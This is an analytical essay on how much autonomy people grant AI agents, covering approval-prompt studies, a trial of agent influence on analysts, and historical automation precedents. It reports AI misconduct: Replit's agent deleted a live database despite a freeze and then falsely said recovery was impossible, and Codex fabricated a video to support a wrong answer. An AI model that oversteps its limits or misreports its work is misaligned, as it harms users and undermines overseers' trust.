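The best evidence that people give agents less freedom than they can handle comes from comparing people with access to similar agents. Johnston and colleagues argue that if only the model's capability mattered, people would use Codex in similar ways wherever the same model was available. In June 2026, people inside OpenAI used it very differently from people outside.

| | Individual users | Outside organizations | OpenAI staff |
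|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active ChatGPT or Codex users who used Codex | Under 1% | 17% | Almost all |
| Codex users who ran several agents at once during a week | 36% | 33% | 89% |
| Codex users who used a "skill" (a reusable set of instructions) during a week | 26% | 30% | 96% |

OpenAI's staff are unusual in that they have no usage limits, know the models well, and do a lot of work close to what the agents do best. The figures also measure use rather than permission, and someone who runs one agent may have only one job for it. But the differences are large enough that agents could probably do considerably more in ordinary companies than they do now.

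They also suggest that such a gap can close quickly. In January, OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex. By early April it produced about 20% of their AI output, and within another month about 75%. Codex improved over this period, but OpenAI also ran training sessions and pushed every department to adopt it. The willingness view is right only if the gap lasts, and among these lawyers and recruiters most of it disappeared within months once their employer pushed for adoption.

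Experienced programmers probably give agents only slightly less freedom than the agents can handle, and this gap has likely shrunk since February. The gap is larger for most other office workers, but much of it seems to be work that nobody has tried giving to an agent, rather than work people refuse to hand over. People are most clearly reluctant about personal matters such as mental health, where many say they would want no automation even from an AI that could do everything. None of these studies measured how reliable agents are in those areas, so the size of the gap there is unknown.

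## Do people give agents more freedom than their reliability justifies?

Some people approve agents' commands without reading them, adopt an agent's judgment as their own, and connect barely tested software to their email. On the willingness view, we would expect people to hold agents back instead. If these people are delegating too much, their caution can't be what limits their agents' autonomy.

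### Approving without reading

Permission prompts let users stop a coding agent before it does damage. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts they see, and a quarter of sessions start with prompts switched off. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point either bypassed the prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

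A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will still approve 99.9% of commands. Anthropic contrasts the approval rate for commands with the 39% of plans that users reject. But people may reject a plan because they want something else built, while most commands are small steps in work they have already agreed to.

To find out whether people would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it didn't run anything harmful. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

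Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The 13.6% is an estimate of *q*, the share of errors a reviewer catches, which was 80% in the earlier example of a $5 review and a $1,000 error. With *q* = 0.136, the review costs more than it saves once the agent gets more than 96.3% of tasks right, rather than 99.4%. With *q* = 0.05, that threshold falls to 90%.

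If clicking "approve" takes five seconds of a $60-an-hour programmer's time, it costs about 8 cents, much less than $5. Even a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of $1,000 errors is worth that cost if the agent makes at least one such error in about every 1,600 commands. So the prompts can be worth keeping even though about six in seven dangerous commands get through. The danger is that a company will assume approved commands have been checked. On Feng and colleagues' scale, a user who approves every prompt without checking it counts as an approver (L4), but the agent has almost as much freedom as it would at L5.

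Anthropic had a commercial reason to show that manual approval works badly, since it was making automated approval the default. But Simon Willison, an independent developer, also thinks that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. He still wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

### Why attention fades

People tend to watch a system less carefully once it usually works, which researchers call automation complacency. As a result, *q* tends to fall as the agent improves. Suppose a new model makes a tenth as many errors, and reviewers, who now rarely see one, catch half the share they used to. Review then prevents a twentieth of the losses it did before. It may no longer be worth its cost, even though the agent still makes some expensive mistakes.

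Expertise doesn't always protect people from software's mistakes. The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks possible cancers. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the software. Six people is a very small group, but the result should still worry a hospital that relies on its best readers to catch the software's mistakes.

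Some of the decline in careful reading of agents' work is a reasonable response to having too much to read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Many of them now build tools to monitor the agents instead.

### Following the agent's judgment

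Experts who work with an agent usually assume that they still make the important decisions. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, details the October 2026 trial mentioned earlier, which tested this assumption.

In the trial, the 50 analysts used Claude Code to analyze a data set about a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate whether an advisory program had made the farms more productive, and then recommend expanding or ending it. The analysis involved four choices that each had two defensible answers, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs. For each choice, a coin flip that the analysts didn't know about determined which answer the agent would favor. The agent then made the best honest case for that answer.

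The analysts chose the agent's favored answer 86% of the time, compared with about half the time if they had ignored the agent. Some had no opinion to begin with, but according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), those who had taken a side switched in 60% of the cases where the agent argued against them. In 39% of all decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

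The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. A coin flip also determined which recommendation it favored, but this shifted the analysts' choices by only 17 percentage points, compared with 72 for the four earlier decisions, and the effect wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). But the earlier decisions also affected the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for those four decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations correctly, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

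It isn't clear that the analysts delegated too much. Both answers were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and it may even have been wise. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it.

The trial is better evidence that a person's signature may show little about who made the decisions. When explaining their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. A manager reading those explanations would probably conclude that the analysts had weighed the options independently. A reviewer looking for errors wouldn't notice anything either, because both answers were acceptable.

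The effect could be smaller in ordinary work. The researchers told the agent to argue for one side, they used only one artificial task, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. But KIberblick reports that even an agent with no assigned side chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Many companies using the same model could therefore reach similar conclusions and mistake them for independent agreement.

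*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) suggests telling the agent to point out each choice and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. This could restore some of the analyst's influence, though the trial didn't test it.

### Two agents with too much access

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was trying out the agent. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The project was under a freeze that ruled out any changes, and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. After the deletion, the agent wrongly told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored, but he recovered it.

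Lemkin had asked for a suitable level of autonomy, but the agent still had access to the live database. The data was safe only as long as the agent followed instructions, which it didn't do reliably enough. Users can give an agent too much freedom without meaning to if they assume that telling it not to do something makes it unable to.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began separating the databases its agent experiments on from those that hold live data. Replit no longer lets the agent modify a live database. Lemkin was angry at first and asked how anyone could use such a tool for real work, but he was later fairly optimistic, describing the experience to Fortune as "good, important steps on a journey".

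People gave the agent OpenClaw broad access on a much larger scale. OpenClaw is free software that runs on a user's machine and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It can read and write files, send email and shop for its user. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) reported in January that OpenClaw had collected more than 85,000 stars, a kind of bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub in about a week.

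Nobody could have known after a week whether the agent was reliable enough for this much freedom. A user who had given it 100 tasks without seeing an error could be confident only that it failed less than about 3% of the time. That is a weak basis for letting it send email unsupervised, and ordinary tasks wouldn't show how it behaves when someone attacks it.

Some users also left the agent's control panel open to the internet. MITRE (2026), a nonprofit research organization, describes a researcher who found hundreds of exposed panels and could use them to get passwords for other services. OECD's *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* (2026) gives a much higher figure and reports that attackers took over some systems. The true number is uncertain. Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* found 24,478 servers that ran the software, but most weren't online.

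These owners probably didn't mean to let strangers in, so the open panels aren't good evidence of the risks they would knowingly accept. But if distrust strongly limited what people let agents do, it should have stopped people who didn't understand the software from connecting it to their email and files. Still, people who install an experimental agent in its first weeks are unusually enthusiastic, and these counts leave out anyone who considered OpenClaw and decided against it.

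### Would people be more careful with more at stake?

Anthropic's testers had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own projects and a wrong click wouldn't have deleted a database they needed. Some may also have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. A programmer with access to a company's payment system would probably read more carefully, so 13.6% may be too low an estimate for serious work.

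But people also let harmful actions through on real projects. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among the flagged sessions where users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the level of deleting rows from a live database. An AI model graded the harm. The rate in ordinary sessions is probably much lower, because flagged sessions are more likely to contain problems.

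Drivers have far more at stake, and some still rely too much on automation. Tesla's Autopilot can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. In 2018, a car on Autopilot hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, and the driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed Autopilot's limitations, the driver's overreliance on it, and distraction, probably from a phone game.

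The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety in the US, reviewed 956 crashes in an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that it closed in April 2024. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The agency also identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver appeared to play a role. It concluded that drivers expected Autopilot to do more than it could, and that the car did too little to keep them paying attention.

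So even the risk of death doesn't reliably keep people attentive. But crash reports leave out the drivers who watched the road and took over in time, so we can't use them to estimate how common overreliance is. A driver has to stay alert for hours while almost nothing happens, whereas a coding agent can stop and wait for an answer. That should make reviewing an agent's commands easier than supervising a car, although Anthropic's testers did badly even when the agent waited for them.

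### When skipping the check makes sense

Much of what people delegate is easy to undo, and they may be right not to check it. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains a dangerous command that would do $1,000 of damage. The expected loss is 10 cents per prompt, while 30 seconds of careful reading costs 50 cents at $60 an hour. A user who approves every prompt without reading it saves money, even though they would do very badly on Anthropic's test. If the same command would do $100,000 of damage, the expected loss rises to $10 per prompt, and careful reading is worth the 50 cents.

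Good backups can therefore make it reasonable to give an agent more freedom, even if the agent is no more reliable. The Stack quotes Masad as saying that Replit could restore a whole project with one click. But backups can't unsend an email or make a leaked password secret again, and Lemkin's agent wrongly reported that a restore was impossible. A user who believed that report might have lost the data for good.

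A user may also sensibly delegate more after an agent behaves badly. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding from Galapagos Island*, Luu describes asking OpenAI's Codex to find the change that introduced a bug. Codex named the wrong change and supported its answer with a convincing video. Luu then tried to reproduce the bug by hand and discovered that the video showed a fake reproduction in an artificial browser. Codex's next answer was correct, the exercise still saved a lot of time, and Luu started using agents more heavily. An employer would probably fire a person who fabricated evidence like this, but Luu could check Codex's answer and lost little when it was wrong.

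People who click through permission prompts may still be supervising the agent. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt Claude more often than new ones, so some of them are probably still watching the work as a whole. This kind of supervision can work well when an agent gradually goes off track, but it is much less useful against a single command that deletes a database before anyone can react.

### Individuals and institutions

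This evidence counts strongly against one version of the willingness view, in which ordinary users are too cautious to let agents work alone. Many programmers and hobbyists let agents act with little or no effective supervision, sometimes before they could know whether the agents were reliable enough. This also fits poorly with the capability view. If reliability determined how quickly agents gained autonomy, people would wait for agents to become reliable, but at least some people give them freedom sooner.

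The freedom that programmers and hobbyists give agents is weak evidence of what a hospital or bank would allow. A bank must answer to customers, auditors and regulators, whereas a hobbyist who installs OpenClaw mostly risks their own data.

Organizations have also tightened controls after users ran into problems. Replit took away its agent's access to live data. Tesla recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to add warnings and controls to Autopilot, though regulators later opened another investigation into whether the changes were enough. Intelligibberish's *OpenClaw's Month From Hell* (2026), a less established source, reports that Meta and other companies banned OpenClaw from their work machines. Anthropic promotes automated approval but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

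How well a limit on an agent's autonomy holds depends on how the institution enforces it. If a bank requires a clerk to approve every payment, a tired clerk may approve nearly everything, and the agent would then have autonomy in practice that the bank withholds on paper. If the bank never gives the agent the ability to send money, the limit holds however little attention the clerk pays. So the willingness view is most plausible where institutions deny agents access altogether, or where the law or another company can stop them, and least plausible where the only safeguard is a person clicking "approve".

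## How long did earlier automation wait for permission?

Companies and regulators have often kept people beside machines that seemed able to work alone. Office elevators had operators long after the invention of the push button, and airliners that can land themselves still carry two pilots. At first sight, this history strongly supports the view that agents' autonomy will be limited by what people will let them do.

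But a long wait supports it only if the machine was good enough when the wait began. We should count just the years when *C* was above *P*, and a successful demonstration doesn't show that a machine can handle everyday use. So for each machine below, it helps to know when someone first showed that it worked, when it could routinely work alone, and whether it was ready at the earlier date.

### Elevators

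The history of the machines suggests that the wait for passengers to accept driverless elevators was much shorter than in a popular version of the story. In that version, engineers had a driverless elevator by 1900, nervous passengers refused to ride in it for half a century, and a strike by New York's operators changed their minds.

Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series by the architectural historian Lee Gray, describes a patent that Andrew Coyle applied for in 1891. Coyle's car had a button for each floor, and a single press took the passenger there and stopped the car. Over the next two decades, private houses and small apartment buildings began using push-button elevators without operators, so there was hardly any wait for permission in these buildings.

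The same machines would have been impractical in an office tower. Gray explains that the car answered only one call at a time, so everyone else waited. It had to run slowly to stop reliably level with the floor, and passengers had to open and close the doors by hand.

In May 1925, engineers at the elevator company Otis applied for patents on a system that needed no operator, could coordinate several cars and picked up everyone going the same way. Landlords had reason to want it because operators were expensive. Otis estimated in 1927 that two elevators running day and night needed four operators, who cost about $4,000 a year. But passengers still worked the doors by hand, and owners of busy buildings typically didn't use the system. Gray suspects that the powered doors of the time were too crude to be safe without an operator. Otis also designed versions that kept an operator, who did little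 more than press the floor buttons and work the doors.

On September 24, 1945, 15,000 elevator operators, doormen, porters and maintenance workers walked out of New York's commercial buildings. According to Freeman's *Working-Class New York*, the strike kept more than 1.5 million people from work and cost the economy an estimated $100 million. After five days, the governor pressed both sides to accept an arbitrator, whose terms favored the strikers. The strike may well have increased interest in automatic elevators, because it showed landlords how much they depended on operators and the settlement probably made operators more expensive. But Freeman calls automatic elevators "a rarity" at the time, and landlords couldn't simply have switched to them. The first new office building with self-service elevators, the Atlantic Refining Company's in Dallas, opened only around 1950, according to the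 Southeastern Architectural Archive (2011).

In a patent application from May 1950, described in Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design*, an Otis construction supervisor still called operatorless elevators "not practical in office buildings" with heavy traffic. He proposed that operators watch the cars by closed-circuit television and control them from the lobby.

Reluctance was clearest a few years later, when *P* really was below *C*. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* quotes a 1954 New Yorker article reporting that most elevators going into big new buildings could run automatically but would have operators until owners thought their tenants "brave enough" to press the buttons. To help, the manufacturer Westinghouse installed a recorded voice that told passengers what to do.

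The wait for automatic elevators didn't last very long. New York had 35,000 elevator operators in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963, according to a union president's count in a news story reproduced by Real Time 1960s. The number fell by about 9% a year, and part of the delay must have come from the time needed to replace old elevators. Some of the remaining unease was also reasonable, because operators had provided some security that automatic elevators didn't. The story mentions young women who wouldn't board an empty car and felt safer in a crowd.

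### Metro trains

London's Victoria line opened in 1968 with trains that drove themselves between stations. An operator in the cab closed the doors, pressed two buttons to start the train and took over if something went wrong. The line still has operators almost six decades later.

However, the 1968 system couldn't have run the line alone. It controlled the train's speed and stopping, but it couldn't detect a person on the track or a coat caught in a door, or lead passengers out of a smoky tunnel. Engineers later dealt with falls onto the track mostly by changing the station instead of the train. When Lille opened a driverless metro in 1983, doors along the platform edge kept people off the track. Paris did the same on Line 14, which has been driverless since it opened in 1998.

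Converting an old line took longer. Paris Line 1 opened in 1900 and is one of the city's busiest. Its operator, RATP, added platform doors at every station and bought new trains. In November 2011 it started running some of the new trains without drivers, alongside trains that still had drivers. By the end of 2012 the whole line was driverless, 29 years after Lille.

Public fear can't explain much of this delay, because Parisians had been riding driverless trains on Line 14 for over a decade. The technology was good enough long before 2012, but RATP had to pay for the new equipment, install it without closing Line 1 and find other work for the drivers. This case doesn't clearly support either view, since the limit was neither the technology's ability nor anyone's refusal to trust it.

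### Airliners

In June 1965, a British European Airways Trident made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers on board. An Airbus A350 has since taxied, taken off and landed by itself while its two pilots held their hands over the controls, according to FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now*. Large airliners still need at least two pilots.

Manufacturers have proposed a fairly small change, described in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), that would leave one pilot in the cockpit for long stretches of the cruise while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on this and on flights with a single pilot throughout. The cruise proposal had to be at least as safe as having two pilots on duty, and EASA suggested that help from the ground and a better cockpit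 might make up for the absent pilot.

The research ended in June 2025. With current cockpits, an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", according to the report quoted in AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025). AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the unsolved problems, including pilots falling ill or getting drowsy and having no colleague to catch mistakes. EASA wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" before anyone proposes smaller crews again. Dubois reports in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that without EASA's support, Airbus's automation project Dragonfly may remain at the research stage for years.

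The researchers found that nobody could show one pilot would be as safe as two, not that one would definitely be less safe. The rule therefore puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove the second pilot. That can make sense when accidents are so expensive. Suppose a second pilot costs $500 per flight and a crash costs $1 billion. The second pilot is worth the money if having one prevents more than one crash in two million flights. By the earlier rule for error-free tasks, an airline would need about six million flights without a crash to be 95% confident that its crash rate was below one in two million.

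An automatic landing is also a poor test of whether a plane needs two pilots. They deal with engine fires and sick passengers, and they catch each other's mistakes. Each pilot also protects the passengers from the other. In May 2026 the regulator, EASA, revised its advice on how many people should be in the cockpit. The revised advice, *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026), cites the French investigation of the 2015 Germanwings crash, in which a co-pilot locked the captain out and deliberately flew into a mountain.

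Reducing the crew to one pilot makes this problem worse, although a plane that needed no pilot wouldn't have it. Partial automation can therefore be more dangerous than either a full crew or full automation, and regulators may reasonably refuse it even if they would accept full automation.

### Sedasys

Sedasys, a machine made by a division of Johnson & Johnson, gave the anesthetic propofol to healthy adults during colonoscopies and examinations of the upper digestive tract. It monitored their oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure, and checked whether they were responsive by prompting them to squeeze a handset. If their oxygen fell too low or they stopped breathing, it stopped the drug.

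Sedasys was attractive because it could make sedation cheaper. In the US, propofol's label limits its use to people trained in general anesthesia, who are expensive. Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) reports that Sedasys could cut the cost of sedation from $2,000 per procedure to between $150 and $200. The potential market was also growing. According to *Developments in procedural sedation for adults*, anesthesia staff took part in 16.7% of US outpatient colonoscopies in 2006 and 58.1% in 2015, at considerable expense and with little effect on measures of quality.

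The US Food and Drug Administration's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) gives the official history of Sedasys. The FDA agreed in April 2008 to review the machine faster than usual, and its outside advisers recommended approval in May 2009. But in February 2010 the FDA refused approval, citing insufficient evidence. Europe and Canada approved the machine three months later. The manufacturer appealed, withdrew the appeal in 2011, and won FDA approval in May 2013. The three-year gap between the approvals is good evidence that permission can vary while a machine's ability stays the same.

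In the main trial, patients on Sedasys did better than patients given older sedatives on a measure that combines how often, how far and for how long their oxygen fell (23.6 compared with 88.0). *Artificial Intelligence in Anesthesia* reports that they also had fewer adverse events (5.8% compared with 8.7%). But the FDA noted that deeper sedation than intended was more common with Sedasys. The trial also didn't compare Sedasys with an anesthesiologist giving propofol, the service it might replace.

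The FDA therefore required hospitals to have an anesthesia professional on site, ready to respond to an emergency. To get this rule lifted, the manufacturer had to complete two studies. One needed 7,430 patients, enough for 99% confidence that anesthesia professionals had to rescue no more than one patient in 1,000. The rule would stay if there were two rescues, or one that resulted from poor training. The other study, with 866 patients, tested how staff responded to alarms. One failure to respond would keep the rule in place, even if the machine had worked perfectly.

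These conditions are strict, but the FDA was changing who could give a drug that can stop a patient's breathing, and it needed to know whether the new people could cope. The conditions were a problem for the manufacturer because hospitals had to pay for both the machine and the anesthesia professional while the company collected the evidence. One professional could be available to several rooms, so hospitals could still save some money, but probably much less than the headline figures suggest.

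Sedasys went on sale in October 2014. Only a handful of US hospitals bought it, and Johnson & Johnson gave it up in March 2016. NCSES's *Case study*, a summary by a US government statistics agency, attributes the failure to opposition from the American Society of Anesthesiologists, approval for only a small number of procedures, and safety limits that made the machine less useful. Most hospitals wouldn't have saved money by buying it.

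Doctors also had practical complaints. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* says the machine could reduce sedation by itself but not increase it, worked too slowly for short procedures, and provided only moderate sedation, which left patients and doctors dissatisfied. However, AORN's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System* reports that users liked how quickly patients recovered.

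Of these cases, Sedasys best supports the willingness view, because it did well in a trial but was never allowed to work without an anesthesia professional nearby. *Robotic Anesthesia*, which appeared soon after the approval, argues more broadly that only regulation stood in the way of automated anesthesia. But Sedasys failed commercially even where hospitals had permission to use it. A more capable machine, which could safely deepen sedation as well as lighten it, might have sold despite the requirement to have a professional nearby.

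### Robotaxis

In October 2015, a blind man rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a Google car that had no steering wheel or pedals. Google's project became the company Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. In August 2023, California allowed Waymo and its competitor Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

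The wait was about five years in Phoenix and eight in San Francisco. Reluctance to allow driverless cars probably explains little of the wait in Phoenix. Arizona put few restrictions on them, but Waymo kept safety drivers in most of its cars for years because one successful ride was little evidence of how the car would handle a busy junction or a flooded road. San Francisco has harder streets and a stricter regulator, and it isn't clear how much each contributed to the additional three years.

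Cruise soon showed how quickly a state can withdraw permission. In October 2023, one of its cars hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. Waymo kept its permits, so the state was judging Cruise and its cars rather than driverless cars in general.

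Permission to run driverless vehicles still depends on the place. In California, a company needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to run cars without drivers and another from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. By the end of 2025, Waymo was carrying paying passengers without drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars can request advice from remote staff in confusing situations, so the staff are more like consultants than observers on Feng and colleagues' scale. Permission may take longer for trucks because unions are campaigning to keep people in them.

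### Knight Capital

Sometimes permission comes first. Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of the trading volume in listed American shares, let its software split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market without a person approving each one. On August 1, 2012, that software lost the company more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains how this happened. Knight had written new code for a program that the New York Stock Exchange was starting that day. A technician copied it to seven of eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on that function. When orders arrived with that setting, the eighth server started the old function, which no longer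 stopped once it had bought or sold enough. It turned 212 customer orders into four million trades.

People were watching, but they couldn't help much. Before the market opened, an internal system that wasn't designed as an alarm sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the unwanted shares piling up when trading began. The account holding the shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop new orders. Knight's engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused the same error on those servers.

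The US Securities and Exchange Commission said that having a second technician check the installation could have prevented this. Suppose the check cost $1,000 and had an 80% chance of catching the mistake. By the earlier formula, it would have been worth the cost if the chance of a $460 million error was greater than one in 368,000. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a system used test data in live trading. It fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send bad orders.

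The SEC had adopted a rule in 2010 that required brokers to have controls against such errors, and it found that Knight had broken it, so permissive regulation wasn't the only problem. The version of the software running on August 1 had no record of working, but Knight gave it the same freedom that the old version had earned through a long record.

### Comparing the waits

Each wait in the table starts at the first convincing demonstration, which generally makes the wait look as long as possible. For Paris Line 1, it starts at the opening of Lille's metro.

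| Case | Shown to work | Allowed to work alone | Wait | Main cause | Ready at the earlier date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevators in busy offices | 1925 | From about 1950 | 25 years | Doors and traffic control, then nervous tenants | No |
| Victoria line | 1968 | Not yet | 58 years so far | The system only drives the train | No |
| Paris Line 1 | 1983 | 2012 | 29 years | Rebuilding an old line | Yes, but only on lines built for it |
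| Airliners | 1965 | Not yet | 61 years so far | Rare emergencies and the need for cross-checking | No |
| Sedasys | 2009 | Never | Withdrawn after 7 years | Regulation, opposition and a limited product | Perhaps, for light sedation |
| Robotaxis | 2015 | 2020 in Phoenix, 2023 in San Francisco | 5 to 8 years | Making the cars reliable, then local permission | No |
| Knight Capital's new code | Never | 2012 | None | No check before use | No |

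Most of the long waits are much shorter if we exclude the years when the machine wasn't ready. For office elevators, the period of clear reluctance lasted perhaps about ten years, and for airliners nobody has shown that it has begun. Sedasys is the only case in which regulators had access to a machine that arguably worked and a strong profession opposed it.

Still, a forecaster may not care whether a delay was justified. If a hospital takes ten years to establish that an agent is safe, the agent will work under supervision for those ten years, even if it was safe all along. The willingness view would then be right about how much autonomy agents get, although "willingness" would be a slightly misleading name for a lack of evidence.

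### Are these cases typical?

People remember elevators and airliners because the waits were so long. They rarely talk about machines that were accepted in their first year, so a list of famous delays can't show how long automation usually waits for permission.

The economist James Bessen found that automation had eliminated only one of the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, the elevator operator, as the World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017) reports. Usually, machines take over some of a job's tasks and people keep the rest. That could be because institutions keep people involved or because most jobs include something machines can't do, so Bessen's result doesn't favor either view.

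Older machines spread at very different speeds. *Non-Manufacturing Industries*, a chapter published by the National Bureau of Economic Research when sound films were still new, reports that sound films quickly put theater musicians out of work, while railway maintenance was slow to mechanize. Laws discouraged painters from using spray guns but encouraged railroads to use mechanical stokers, which feed coal to a locomotive's fire, so regulation does not always delay automation.

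Most of the historical waits were probably longer than those for software agents will be, because they involved physical equipment. A landlord who has just bought an elevator won't replace it for decades, and RATP needed years to add doors to its platforms, but Anthropic could make automated approval the default for individual Claude Code users with an update. Companies may still need to reorganize their work before agents are much use to them, as factories did when they switched to electric power, but they don't have to wait for old equipment to wear out.

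Proving that expensive failures are rare enough is hard even when no physical equipment is involved, so the problem applies to agents that make large payments as well as to airliners.

### Which machines do software agents resemble?

An agent's situation depends on its job, so the same model can resemble several of these machines.

A small company that lets an agent file its receipts is like the owner of a house with a push-button elevator in 1900. Few people depend on the machine, its mistakes do little harm, and it doesn't need to handle heavy use. We should expect small users like these to give agents a lot of autonomy years before large companies do, as many hobbyists and programmers already have.

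Driverless metros depend on platform doors that keep people away from the train, and software has cheaper equivalents. A company can keep an agent away from its live database, as Replit now does, or let it pay bills from an account that never holds more than $2,000. Like backups, these measures reduce *L*, the loss from an uncaught error. But just as platform doors wouldn't help a robotaxi, these measures work less well for an agent that must deal with strangers by email.

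Airline crews are comparable to people who check each other's work in other jobs, such as making large bank transfers. If a bank replaces one of two clerks with an agent, the remaining clerk resembles the lone pilot, who has less to do, may stop paying attention and has no colleague to notice. The bank may have good reason to keep both clerks until the agent can do the entire job, and then remove both. The autonomy it grants the agent would then stay flat for a long time and jump, and an observer could easily think the bank had been stubborn and then changed its mind.

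Medical agents may face the same problem as Sedasys. A regulator could approve one on the condition that a doctor is available, and the doctor's salary could use up most of the savings. But unlike Sedasys, an agent that advises patients or writes prescriptions doesn't need a new machine in every hospital, so its developer could collect evidence from thousands of patients fairly quickly if regulators allowed it to operate.

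Robotaxis are probably the closest precedent for how permission for AI agents might develop because, like agents, they run on software that a company can update or switch off everywhere. Cruise lost its permits within weeks of one serious accident. An agent that thousands of companies use could lose their trust just as suddenly, since a fault in one copy is likely to exist in all of them.

Knight Capital's trading software is the closest match to AI agents in speed. A person can take over a car, but nobody can review four million trades as they happen. When an agent acts this fast, people have to review it before it starts, and automatic limits have to stop it when something goes wrong. Agents also change often, so a company could easily repeat Knight's mistake of trusting a new version because of the old one's record.

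## Do liability and oversight laws hold agents back?

Knight Capital paid for its software's mistakes, and a company that uses an AI agent can usually expect to do the same. An agent has no money and no legal existence of its own, so anyone it harms has to claim from the company that used it or the one that supplied it. That liability can lead a company to supervise an agent more closely even if the agent's reliability hasn't changed.

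Liability raises *L*, the loss from an uncaught error in the earlier review formula. If a review costs $5 and an error costs the company $1,000, the company could drop the review once the agent is 99.4% reliable. If the error also costs customers $9,000 and they can claim that from the company, the agent has to be about 99.94% reliable. An agent that errs once in 500 tasks (99.8% reliable) would then stay under review, although it could work alone if the customers had no claim.

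This caution may be justified, because the customers' $9,000 is a real loss and a company that ignored it would delegate too much. Liability holds autonomy below what reliability justifies only if the company expects to pay more than the harm it causes, or can't tell how much it will have to pay. Suppose the mistake does only $1,000 of harm, but the company sees a one-in-ten chance that a court will award $100,000. Its expected loss is then $10,900, and the threshold is again about 99.94%. Unclear law can therefore slow delegation about as much as a tenfold increase in the harm.

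### One wrong payment

Suppose a fraudster sends a forged invoice in a real supplier's name with new bank details, and the agent pays it $40,000.

Under contract law, a company whose AI agent pays a fraudster instead of a supplier normally still owes the supplier. It can't avoid the debt by saying that no employee approved the payment. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, lets software form a binding contract even when no person has reviewed its actions. The supplier may have to share the loss if its own carelessness helped the fraudster. In a 2018 case in which a car dealer had paid a hacker for 20 Ford Explorers, a US appeals court told the trial court to determine which side could better have prevented the fraud.

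The company could also try to recover the money from the agent's developer, but software contracts commonly cap such claims. If the cap is a year's fees of $12,000, the company loses at least $28,000.

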